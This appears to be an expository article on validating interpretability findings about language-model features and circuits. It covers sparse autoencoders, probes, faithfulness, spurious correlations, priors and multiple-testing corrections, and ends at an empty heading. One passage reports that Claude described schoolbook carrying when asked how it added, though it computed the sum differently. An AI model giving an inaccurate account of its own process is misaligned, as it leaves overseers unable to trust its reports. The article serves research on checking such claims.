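# Validating interpretability findings against spurious patterns: what the knowledge discovery process requires of claims about model features and circuits

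## Knowledge discovery, data mining and the search for features in neural networks

Knowledge discovery in databases is the process of getting from raw data to findings that someone can rely on and use. Data mining is the step in which an algorithm searches prepared data for patterns. In *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery in Databases*, Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996) argued against the common practice of treating the two terms as synonyms. An algorithm will return patterns from almost any data, and most of the work of finding out whether they mean anything happens outside the algorithm.

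Their examples came from retailing, banking and astronomy. The distinction now also applies to the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behavior from its internal computations, relies heavily on automated searches through those numbers. These searches return many candidate explanations, some of which are meaningless.

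### The process and its nine steps

Fayyad and colleagues define knowledge discovery as a nontrivial process of identifying "valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable" patterns in data. "Nontrivial" excludes plain calculation, such as averaging a column. A pattern is a statement in some chosen language that describes part of the data, or a model that fits that part. A valid pattern holds on new data with some degree of certainty, so fitting the records it came from is not enough. The pattern should also be new, at least to the system and preferably to the user, and bring some benefit. People should be able to understand it, if not immediately then after further processing.

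Fayyad and colleagues count a pattern as knowledge if it scores above a threshold on a measure of interest, in which the user combines validity, novelty, usefulness and simplicity. They admit that this is not a philosophical definition and call it "purely user oriented and domain specific".

That works well for a bank, which can set its threshold by the money it saves. It works less well for someone who claims that a network represents sentiment in a certain way, because that claim is true or false regardless of how anyone hopes to use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, proposes a compromise in which researchers freely choose what to explain, which forms of explanation to admit and how to measure error. Once they have made those choices, the network determines which explanation does best, whatever the researchers' purposes.

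The process itself has nine steps:

1. Learn about the domain and what people already know of it, and identify the goal from the customer's point of view.
2. Create a target data set by selecting records and variables.
3. Clean the data: deal with noise, missing entries and known changes over time.
4. Reduce or transform the data into a representation that suits the goal.
5. Match the goal to a general type of method, such as classification, regression or clustering.
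6. Choose the particular algorithm, the models it may consider and its settings.
7. Mine the data, that is, search for patterns.
8. Interpret the patterns, and go back to any earlier step if need be.
9. Act on the result: use it, build it into another system or document it, and check it for conflicts with what people believed before.

Data mining is the seventh step of the knowledge discovery process. Most earlier research had focused on this step, but Fayyad and colleagues considered the others at least as important in practice. Their list has no separate step for testing a pattern on new data. Their diagram of the process puts evaluation in the same box as interpretation, directly after data mining. The steps need not run in strict order, since the process can loop between any two of them.

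Fayyad and colleagues called running the seventh step alone "data dredging", a term they took from statisticians, who had distrusted computer searches since the 1960s. Anyone who searches a data set for long enough will find patterns that look statistically significant, even if the data are random numbers. Fayyad and colleagues agreed with this complaint but still considered mining legitimate for people who know how to do it, while warning that blind mining is dangerous.

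They also divided the mining step into a language for expressing patterns, a criterion for judging how well a pattern fits, and a search method. The language matters most here. No amount of data will produce an accurate model if the language is too limited to describe the underlying pattern, but with a very rich language the algorithm can fit noise. The article presents neural networks as one of the richer languages, accurate but harder to understand than decision trees. Interpretability researchers now search for patterns in the networks themselves, rather than only using networks to find patterns in data.

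### Activations, features and circuits

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers to predict the next one. At every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. In Pythia-70M, a small open model often used as a test case, each list has 512 entries. Like nearly all current language models, Pythia is a transformer, so each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The residual stream after layer 3 therefore holds the sum of what the layers up to that point have added.

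Studying neurons one at a time often fails because one neuron may respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction assigns a weight to each of the 512 numbers in an activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a single score for how far the activation points in that direction. A feature is a direction, or some more complicated pattern, that someone claims stands for something, such as positive sentiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition, under which a feature must both predict the concept and causally affect how the concept shows in the model's behavior. Much of the literature uses the word for anything an algorithm returns, so it is safer to treat calling something a "feature" as a claim that may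 be false.

A probe is the simplest tool for finding a concept that already has a name. The researcher collects labelled texts, such as positive and negative reviews, records the model's activations on them, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the activations contain information about the label. In a linear probe, the classifier's weights form a direction in activation space.

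A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few items from a long list:

x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + f₃(x)·v₃ + …

Here b is a constant. The v's are fixed directions, and together they make up the dictionary. The f's are the values of the latents, the units of the autoencoder, and for any one input nearly all of them are zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M with 64 times as many directions as the activation has entries, which comes to 32,768. Training chooses the directions, and the rule that computes the latents, so as to make the following quantity small on average over a large body of text:

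‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + |f₃(x)| + …)

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalizes the use of many latents at once, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. (Some newer designs drop the second penalty and keep only the k largest latents.) Neither term measures whether a latent is meaningful or what the model goes on to do with the activation. Many latents do look meaningful to human readers, but they were not trained to be. The reconstruction is also incomplete. In the dictionaries of Marks and colleagues, the remaining error was between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations.

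Features say what a network might represent. A circuit is a claim about how it computes: a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the claimant, carries out some task. The components can be whole layers, parts of layers or SAE latents. To test a circuit, a researcher runs it alone, with every component outside it held at its average value, and asks how much of the model's performance survives. Marks and colleagues measure this faithfulness as

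(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a score on the task, M is the full model, C is the circuit alone and ∅ is the model with everything held at its average. If the full model scores 3.0, the averaged-out model 0.5 and the circuit 2.5, then faithfulness is 2.0 / 2.5, or 0.8. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. A high score says nothing about what is going on in the rest of the network, so Marks and colleagues also measured completeness, by running the model without the circuit and checking that performance collapses.

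Their task was verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject), and they scored the circuits on sentences they had not used in the search. Fewer than 100 components, counting latents and leftover error terms, accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But when they cut one circuit down to 86 components so that people could label each by hand, its faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning it covered about a fifth of the behavior.

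### A search for sentiment features

An analyst who doubts a pattern in a stored database can only look for more records. Researchers studying a neural network can also test a finding by running the model on any text they choose, overwriting an activation partway through the computation, scrambling the weights, or training another model whose inner workings they already know.

The nine steps still apply. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, searched for the latents of Pythia-70M that relate to sentiment, and this search is small enough to follow through each step.

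The goal may be to find latents from which an observer could tell whether a review is positive, or latents that the model itself uses when it processes sentiment. These goals need different evidence. Enkhbayar pursued the first, looking for latents that carry information relevant to predicting the label. There was also prior knowledge to draw on. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) had already found a direction for sentiment in larger Pythia models and in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

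For the target data, Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from a standard collection of movie reviews, each labeled positive or negative by a human, and the residual stream after layer 3. Each of these choices limits the result. A latent that responds to complaints about bad acting will look like a latent for negative sentiment as long as all the texts are about films.

Data cleaning can greatly affect what a study finds. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) sorted their prompts by task, answer and length before comparing them. When they pooled the groups instead, a typical probe mostly picked up differences between the groups. A researcher who skipped the sorting could easily have reported a feature that tracks prompt length as one that represents a more significant concept.

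In the next step, the change of representation, the dictionary turns 512 dense numbers into 32,768 numbers, most of them zero. This step does not fit the 1996 scheme very neatly, because training a dictionary prepares the data for a later search and is also a search for patterns. Mining therefore happens twice, once when the autoencoder learns its directions and again when the researcher ranks the latents, and any errors in the dictionary carry over into the ranking. Enkhbayar took a ready-made dictionary and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, because the statistical method needed more sentences than latents. This left more than 98% of the dictionary untested, and Enkhbayar concedes that the untested part may include rare but important latents.

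Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for exploration, where the researcher wants to know which features exist. For a concept that someone has already named, they regard supervised methods such as probes as more direct. Sentiment is such a concept, so a dictionary may not have been the right type of method. The choice of unit is also open to question. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers tend to assume a phenomenon is organized at whatever level their method happened to return good results, whether neurons, latents or circuits. They recommend treating the unit as a hypothesis and revisiting it once the results are in, which is the same loop as in the 1996 process.

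In the next step, the data mining itself, Enkhbayar scored each of the 512 latents by how much it helped to predict the label, with a correction for the number of latents tested, and selected 129. Latent 8905 ranks first and is active on 74% of the inputs, while latent 26371 ranks third and is active on only 5%.

Enkhbayar reports each leading latent's number, score, activation rate and average strength, but doesn't describe the texts that activate it, so the interpretation step is missing. Enkhbayar suggests that latent 8905 encodes "a broadly relevant sentiment pattern". That may be right, but a latent that is active in three out of four reviews can hardly be a plain marker of praise or complaint unless its activation strength distinguishes the two. Checking this would require reading the reviews. The 77.4% accuracy comes from a classifier scored on the same sentences it was trained on,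 so the requirement of validity on new data is also unmet. Enkhbayar also didn't switch off any latents to see whether the model's output changed. The study does correct for multiple testing, which is more than most searches of this kind do, but the correction doesn't address any of these gaps.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, a low-ranked latent affects the model's output more than the top-ranked one. Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey and gives the answer "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero hardly changes this. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raises the probability to 0.403, even though the edit is only a quarter of the size. They picked the example after their main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

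Labels can be as misleading as rankings. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text, and so would naturally be labelled "reasoning features". They then inserted a few words associated with these latents into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and data set.

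Tigges and colleagues went further in validating their sentiment direction. They fitted it to adjectives in one-line artificial reviews, then tested it on held-out words and on real reviews. In one Pythia model, they also took the value along the direction from a text of one polarity and substituted it while the model processed a text of the other. With the best of five methods for finding the direction, this reversed the model's verdict on every artificial review but on only 53.5% of the real ones, so the artificial reviews alone would have made the result look perfect. With a direction found by simple clustering, the figures were 73% and 15%. When they removed the direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on real reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from the commas, which ranking latents by their correlation with labels would not have revealed. The model apparently stores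 a summary of the clause so far at each comma.

A ranked list can still be useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements because such work generates hypotheses and does not test them. That seems right, and a list of 129 candidates is fine to publish as long as they are presented as untested.

### Four kinds of spurious finding

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also sorts the field's failures into four kinds. This is useful because a fix for one kind may do nothing for another.

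The simplest source of spurious findings is chance, and a related one is unstable estimation. The position paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond because the analysis did not correct for the number of locations it tested. The position paper runs a similar test on a language model with random weights, which encode no learned information about sentiment. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's internal components correlate with the sentiment label at the usual significance level. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations. Instability is harder to detect from a single run. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of a dictionary's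 latents reappear when it is retrained from a different random start.

A finding can also be stable and still belong to a class of explanations that fits poorly. If a researcher assumes that sentiment is one direction, an algorithm will return the best one even if it fits badly. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, measured how much such a direction leaves out. They wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events, each in eight styles that varied the tone or the intended reader, and took the difference in activations within every pair. On average the differences pointed the same way in all three models, with cosine similarities (1 means identical direction) above 0.95. The shared direction described individual pairs much less well, and removing it left 83% to 91% of the length of the difference. Some of that remainder must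 come from wording alone, but Du and colleagues could still use it to identify a pair's tone or audience better than they could after shuffling the labels. The models therefore do have a shared sentiment direction, but it captures only part of how they represent sentiment.

In other findings, the researcher measures one thing and claims another. Usually, a probe can read a concept off the activations although the model does not use it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and ranked 16,384 latents twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's own true-or-false answer was to it. The top 100 latents in each ranking had 12 in common, which is far more than expected by chance but still a small minority. On statements held out of the ranking, removing 28 latents that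 were on both lists flipped 12% of the model's answers, removing 28 that were only on the probe list flipped 8.5%, and removing 28 random ones flipped 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only latents was in the same direction as in the main experiment but narrower. In the main experiment, larger shared sets flipped up to 27% of answers.

Enkhbayar's search is a clear example of this problem. It aimed to distinguish "real computational patterns" from accidental correlations, but human readers supplied the labels, and the analysis never uses the model's own output. Even with careful control of the error rate, such a test can only establish an association with those labels.

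The remaining kind is the most awkward because it can occur even when nothing is wrong with the measurement. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well, a failure of what statisticians call identifiability. Suppose a model has two components, each able on its own to carry the sentiment of a review forward to the final word. One team finds a circuit through the first component, and another finds a circuit through the second. Both circuits reproduce the model's behavior and score near 1 for faithfulness, but each team's explanation treats the other's component as unnecessary. Interventions do not automatically resolve the disagreement. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) points out that when a researcher copies an activation from one run into another and the output changes, the effect may have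 travelled by a parallel route. That paper audited a small sample of interpretability studies, many from abstracts alone, and found no dedicated sections on the assumptions that would exclude such routes; the studies tended to report a validation score instead. Running a million more reviews through both circuits would not help the two teams choose between their explanations.

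## What prior knowledge can and cannot contribute

The two teams with rival sentiment circuits might settle their dispute with new kinds of experiment. They can also draw on their domain prior, which is what they already know or assume about their subject.

Analysts working with a business database use prior knowledge before they run any algorithm. Suppose a bank sets the goal of predicting loan defaults. Its analysts keep income and debt as variables and drop the account number, which could predict default only by accident. They also throw out any rule that depends on a negative age, because nobody has one. The algorithm then has fewer patterns to choose from, so the analysts need fewer records.

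Prior knowledge also determines what counts as surprising. In *What makes patterns interesting in knowledge discovery systems*, Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1996) distinguished objective measures of interest, which depend only on the pattern and the data, from subjective ones, which also depend on the user. They treated a pattern as subjectively interesting if it changes how strongly the user holds some belief. Loan officers gain little from a rule that heavily indebted customers default more often if they are already sure of this, however well the rule fits. A rule that such customers default less often in one town is worth their time, because either the belief fails there or the town's records contain errors.

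To measure how surprising a pattern is, someone has to write down the prior beliefs it is compared with. Bui-Thi, Meysman and Laukens note in *Clustering association rules to build beliefs and discover unexpected patterns* (2020) that earlier researchers had done this by hand, and only in part. Surprise can guide where to look, but it is not evidence that a pattern is real. A latent may be spurious, for example an artifact of the dictionary, whether it contradicts expectations or confirms them, but researchers are less likely to recheck one that confirms them.

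### Where assumptions enter

Some of the priors in interpretability come with the method, where they are easy to overlook. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that the training objective of a sparse autoencoder, the sum of reconstruction error and penalty, has a Bayesian reading. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing

exp(−‖x − x̂‖²) · exp(−λ·(|f₁| + |f₂| + …))

Up to constants, the left-hand factor is the probability of the activation given the latents, and the right-hand factor is the probability of the latents before anyone has seen the activation. The penalty therefore encodes a prior belief that latents are mostly inactive, and λ sets the strength of that belief. The formula for x̂ encodes another belief, that every concept contributes along a fixed direction.

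Researchers use their knowledge of the task when they choose inputs and decide what to look for. The search for verb-agreement circuits, for example, started from a rule of English grammar.

Knowledge of the architecture and the training data matters too. In a transformer language model, the activation at a word can depend on earlier words but not on later ones. Researchers at Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025 that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few features for refusing requests. Anthropic's Claude models learn to refuse later in training, from dialogues, so a dictionary meant to cover refusals needs dialogues in its training text.

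People use concepts such as "positive sentiment" or "truth" to label the texts used to train a probe. They also label latents, naming each one after whatever concept they recognize in the texts that activate it.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can solve one broad class of problems, called disentanglement, without making assumptions. Disentanglement means recovering the separate factors behind a set of data from the data alone, such as the size and color of objects from pictures of them.

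Suppose that two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, generate every picture, and that each follows the standard bell curve. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These new variables are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. The z's can be computed from the u's, so a generator that starts from the u's can produce the same pictures equally often. But changing only the size now changes both variables. An algorithm that uses only the pictures cannot determine whether the z's or the u's generated them, however many pictures it is given. The theorem extends this beyond bell curves to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. For such factors, there are infinitely many transformations of this kind in which every new variable depends on every old one.

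Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that the right assumptions can exploit, so the task may still be feasible in practice. But a researcher needs assumptions about both the method and the data, and should state them. The team also trained more than 12,000 models, running six methods at six penalty strengths with 50 seeds on each of seven data sets. The seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and without the true labels there was apparently no way to tell which models had come out well.

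The theorem does not apply to sparse autoencoders because they assume that concepts are directions and that few are present at once. If only z₁ is present in an activation, with value 1, the penalty for describing the activation with the z's is λ·1. Describing it with the u's takes two entries of about 0.71 each, which raises the penalty to λ·1.41. The penalty therefore favors the z's, which is the right answer if the model's concepts are sparse. If two concepts usually occur together, the penalty may instead favor a direction that merges them, and this may not show up in the reconstruction error.

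### What a wrong assumption does to the result

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Projecting Assumptions* which concepts the common types of sparse autoencoder can find. In the standard ReLU design, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries passes a threshold, so its active region lies on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. The TopK design activates a fixed number k of latents, so it suits the data only if all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

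To test this, Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. Some clusters lay close to the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored latents by F1, which reaches 1 when a latent is active on all of a concept's points and on nothing else. The best ReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster but at most 0.5 on an inseparable one. A new design, SpaDE, which activates latents according to the input's distance from learned reference points, scored 1 on both.

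Hindupur and colleagues built those clusters to break the assumptions, so the result cannot show how often real models break them. But they found a similar gap in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where ReLU latents tracked parts of speech less cleanly than SpaDE's best latents, which scored 1. SpaDE also makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and they do not recommend it for every purpose.

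Language models also represent some concepts in ways that no single direction can capture. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that the days of the week lie on a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways for a dictionary to recover such a shape. It can use a group of directions whose combinations cover the shape, or landmarks placed along it. Ordinary sparse autoencoders use directions. Their latents cannot be negative, so covering a circle takes at least three of them, and most days then activate two. A researcher who read the latents one at a time might label one "early in the week" and have no reason to suspect a circle.

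Time raises a similar problem. The standard objective sums the penalty over tokens, which in the Bayesian reading means multiplying a separate prior probability for each token. Under this prior, the latents at one token are independent of those at the token before, and the expected number of active latents is about the same at the start of a text as at the end. In the activations of real models, Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew as the text went on.

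They then built an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a novel remainder, and imposes sparsity only on the remainder. They compared it with ordinary sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, using sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be the verb. When they grouped the words by the similarity of their latents, the ordinary autoencoders gave the misleading reading and the predictable part gave the correct one. In stories, the ordinary latents mainly grouped repeated words together, while the predictable part grouped words from the same event. The predictable part is a weighted mix of earlier tokens, so some of its smoothness comes from the method, but the method does not determine where one event ends and the next begins.

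The usual measure of fit barely distinguished the two methods, although they support quite different accounts of what the model represents. On stories, the new method explained 73% of the variance and the best ordinary autoencoder explained 72%. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their method also makes an assumption that may be false, namely that the novel remainders are independent over time.

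### How networks add numbers

Arithmetic looks like an ideal case for prior knowledge because people learn at school to add the ones, carry if necessary, and then add the tens. A researcher guided by this method would search the network for something that represents the carry.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small transformer trained on modular addition. In this task the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number p, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network uses rotation about a circle:

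1. It represents the number a by the cosine and sine of an angle w·a, for several values of w. This places a on several circles at once. It does the same for b.
2. It combines them using the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and the matching identity for the sine.
3. It scores each candidate answer c by adding up cos(w(a+b−c)) over the values of w.

Each w is a multiple of 2π/p, so every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. For a wrong answer, the terms partly cancel. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the circular structure from the network. The account doesn't hold for every network, however. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later work found that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

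Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 through two parallel pathways, although one might expect it to carry digits because its training text includes plenty of schoolbook addition. One pathway estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, using features that work like a lookup table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Combining the two results gives 95, a number near 92 that ends in 5.

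When researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the schoolbook method, including "carried the 1". They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate route. Its explanation is therefore better evidence of how people describe addition than of how Claude does it.

The same lookup feature is also active in lists of academic references, where nobody reasoning from the schoolbook method would have thought to look for addition. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the volume appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

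Goodfire's 2026 paper *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, works out "six months after August". The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The obvious guess is a different mechanism, in which the model steps around a circle of twelve months. Instead, it does the addition on circles that track remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle for 5, 8 becomes 3, 6 becomes 1, and the sum is 4, which is the remainder of 14. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, could change the month the model named by moving its position on these circles. However, they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, so the evidence that the model normally works this way is incomplete.

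They also write that they would not have found the mechanism without earlier work showing that language models represent numbers on circles. That prior knowledge came from experiments on other networks, not from how people count months.

Even a prior with that kind of support can mislead on a neighboring task. Researchers studying modular multiplication had looked for the same circles as in addition, and found that the networks appeared to use every frequency, with no simple structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. With a modulus of 113, every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3, and multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, with a modulus of 7, 2 is the remainder of 3² and 6 is the remainder of 3³, so 2 × 6 = 12 should leave the same remainder as 3⁵ = 243, and both leave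 5.

Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo p = 113. When Nguyen analyzed the network with the numbers in their usual order, none of its 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency. Ordering the numbers by exponent instead revealed 496 such neurons, and four frequencies stood out in the network's representation of its inputs. The network apparently turns multiplication into addition and then uses circles. Nguyen found the pattern with ten primes, and with about 80% of seeds for p = 113, but did not intervene on the network to check whether it depends on this structure.

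### Simplicity and other virtues

If the data fit several explanations, something else has to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two research groups produced apparently valid explanations of the same model with incompatible mechanisms. They propose to compare explanations by their virtues, properties that they argue make an explanation more likely to be true. An explanation should be simple, and it should be fruitful, meaning that it predicts data nobody had seen when it was proposed. It should also be hard to vary. For an explanation E with complexity k(E), this means that no small edit to E can raise the value of

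log P(data | E) − k(E)

Any small change to a good explanation must either make it less accurate or add more complexity than the gain in accuracy justifies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that many explanations from sparse autoencoders fail this test. Some latents have so little effect on the model's output that changing them wouldn't make the explanation worse, and researchers often enlarge their dictionaries without a clear justification.

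Simplicity can be measured in different ways, and the measures can disagree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three: the number of things an explanation refers to, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Suppose one dictionary has 32,768 latents and uses 20 per activation, while another has 1,048,576 and uses 19. The larger dictionary is simpler if we count active latents. But identifying one latent takes 15 bits in the smaller dictionary and 20 in the larger. With 8 more bits for each latent's value, the smaller dictionary needs 20 × 23 = 460 bits per activation and the larger needs 19 × 28 = 532, so the smaller is simpler by description length. The usual sparsity penalty is closer to the counting measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer description length for this purpose, partly because it penalizes splitting one concept into ever more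 latents.

Description length also depends on what the reader already knows, and they define it relative to a background theory. To anyone who learned addition at school, "it carries the 1" is a very short explanation, while explaining rotation about several circles takes a page, so a preference for simplicity would have favored the wrong account of how Claude adds. Similarly, Nguyen's network looks very complicated under one ordering of the numbers but needs only four frequencies under another. Researchers can rank explanations by simplicity once they have agreed on a language for them, but their choice of language is itself a prior.

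Anthropic's researchers have the opposite worry, that investigators who begin with human hypotheses will test only what they have already thought of. They want to examine a model with "as few assumptions as possible" so that they can find what they did not expect. They say that simpler tools such as probes may be enough to test a hypothesis, but that thinking of one is often the hard part. They believe their method found mechanisms they would not have guessed, though they admit that they did not register their guesses in advance or make a blind comparison.

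The addition result supports them, but their method also relies on priors. It breaks the model's computation into sparsely active features, which people then name. Given Locatello and colleagues' theorem, an unsupervised method probably cannot do without some such commitment. The worry about human concepts is therefore a good reason to distrust particular priors, especially familiar human procedures and a model's account of itself, but not to try to work without any. In these examples, the mathematics of the task and experiments on other networks were more reliable guides.

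A prior also deserves more trust if the analysis could have contradicted it. Nguyen's reordering might have looked as structureless as the usual order, and number theory gave a reason to try that reordering. A researcher who tries fifty orderings and reports the tidiest has to account for the number tried.

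## Chance findings when thousands of features are searched

Fifty orderings would be a small search by the standards of the field. The dictionary Enkhbayar used for Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents, and a computer can compare every one of them with a label. Suppose none of them is related to the label. For each latent, the researcher computes a p-value, which is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there is really none, and reports the latent if the p-value is below 0.05. Each latent then has a 5% chance of being reported, so the researcher can expect to report about 1,638 of them (32,768 × 0.05). A researcher who searches all six layers of the model for ten concepts runs nearly two million tests and can expect about 98,000 false hits.

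Much smaller searches are also prone to chance findings. With n independent tests at a significance level of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which exceeds 50% at 14 tests and reaches 99% at 90. Geneticists and neuroscientists routinely correct for this. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, still lists methods for testing circuits across thousands of neurons as something statisticians could develop.

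### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 32,768 latents, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 32,768, or about 0.0000015. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%, however the tests are related to each other. Many latents with real but modest associations will miss this threshold, however. The Holm procedure gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer. For n tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

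Someone who wants a list of 200 candidates may not mind if a few are wrong. In that case it makes more sense to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of the reported latents that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose a target rate q, such as 0.1, and give the p-value in position k the limit k·q/m.
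3. Find the last position where the p-value is within its limit.
4. Report that latent and every latent before it, including any that missed their own limits.

Suppose ten latents are tested, the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.032 and 0.038, and the rest are above 0.2. With q = 0.1, the Benjamini-Hochberg limits for those four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value exceeds its limit but the fourth is within its own, so the procedure selects all four. Bonferroni and Holm at the same level would select two.

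If k of the m latents have p-values of t or less, useless latents should account for at most about m·t of them, so the estimated false share is about m·t/k. The procedure keeps this estimate at or below q. If it selects 500 of the 32,768 latents, the p-value limit for the last one is about 0.0015, a thousand times looser than the Bonferroni threshold. However, the FDR is an average over imagined repetitions of the whole study, so any one list may have a higher false share. The standard guarantee also doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests, and the latents of a dictionary often overlap.

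### Counting the whole search

Data miners met this problem on a larger scale. In *Discovering Significant Patterns*, Webb (2007) generated 100 data sets of pure noise, each with 10,000 records and 100 yes-or-no variables, and searched about 12 billion possible rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The program returned 1,000 rules, its maximum, from every data set, even when each rule had to pass a significance test at 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by the number of possible rules gave a threshold of about 4 × 10⁻¹², which no rule passed.

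Some earlier programs had filtered the rules first and then corrected only for those that were left. Webb explains that this is unsound because the filter picks out the rules most likely to pass by chance, so the correction has to cover every rule the program chose from. The same mistake is easy to make with latents. A researcher might rank all 32,768 by their correlation with a label, keep the top 20, and test those on the same data at 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. If all the latents are useless, about 82 of them will have p-values below 0.0025, so the top 20 will all pass. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a similar warning about scanning a network's components or circuits and reporting the best-looking one. It recommends publishing the corrected interval next to the uncorrected estimate so readers can see how much the selection matters.

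Webb's other remedy is holdout evaluation. The researcher splits the data, searches one part by any method, and tests the candidates on the other part, correcting only for the number of candidates. For the 20 latents above, the right threshold on fresh sentences would be 0.0025. Splitting leaves less data for both stages, but the correction is usually many orders of magnitude milder than in direct correction. Across ten real data sets, holdout evaluation found the most rules in seven and direct correction in three, and holdout did relatively better as the search space grew. In one insurance data set, a search without any significance test returned more than 100,000 rules, while the most powerful of the sound methods accepted 78.

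Holdout data also correct the exaggerated correlations that come from selecting the strongest latents, a problem that a stricter threshold makes worse. Suppose there are 300 labeled sentences and a latent's true correlation with the label is 0.1. To pass the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 latents, its measured correlation must be at least about 0.27, nearly three times its true value. The latent can pass only if chance inflates its correlation that much, and if it passes, the correlation reported from those sentences will be exaggerated. Chance also inflates the correlations of latents unrelated to the label. If 32,768 such latents were independent, the best would show a correlation of roughly 0.25 on the original sentences but close to zero on new ones.

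Guo and colleagues avoided this in their study of latents and interventions by using 7,063 prompts to select latents and a separate 1,755 for nearly all their estimates of what those latents do.

### Knockoffs for sentiment latents

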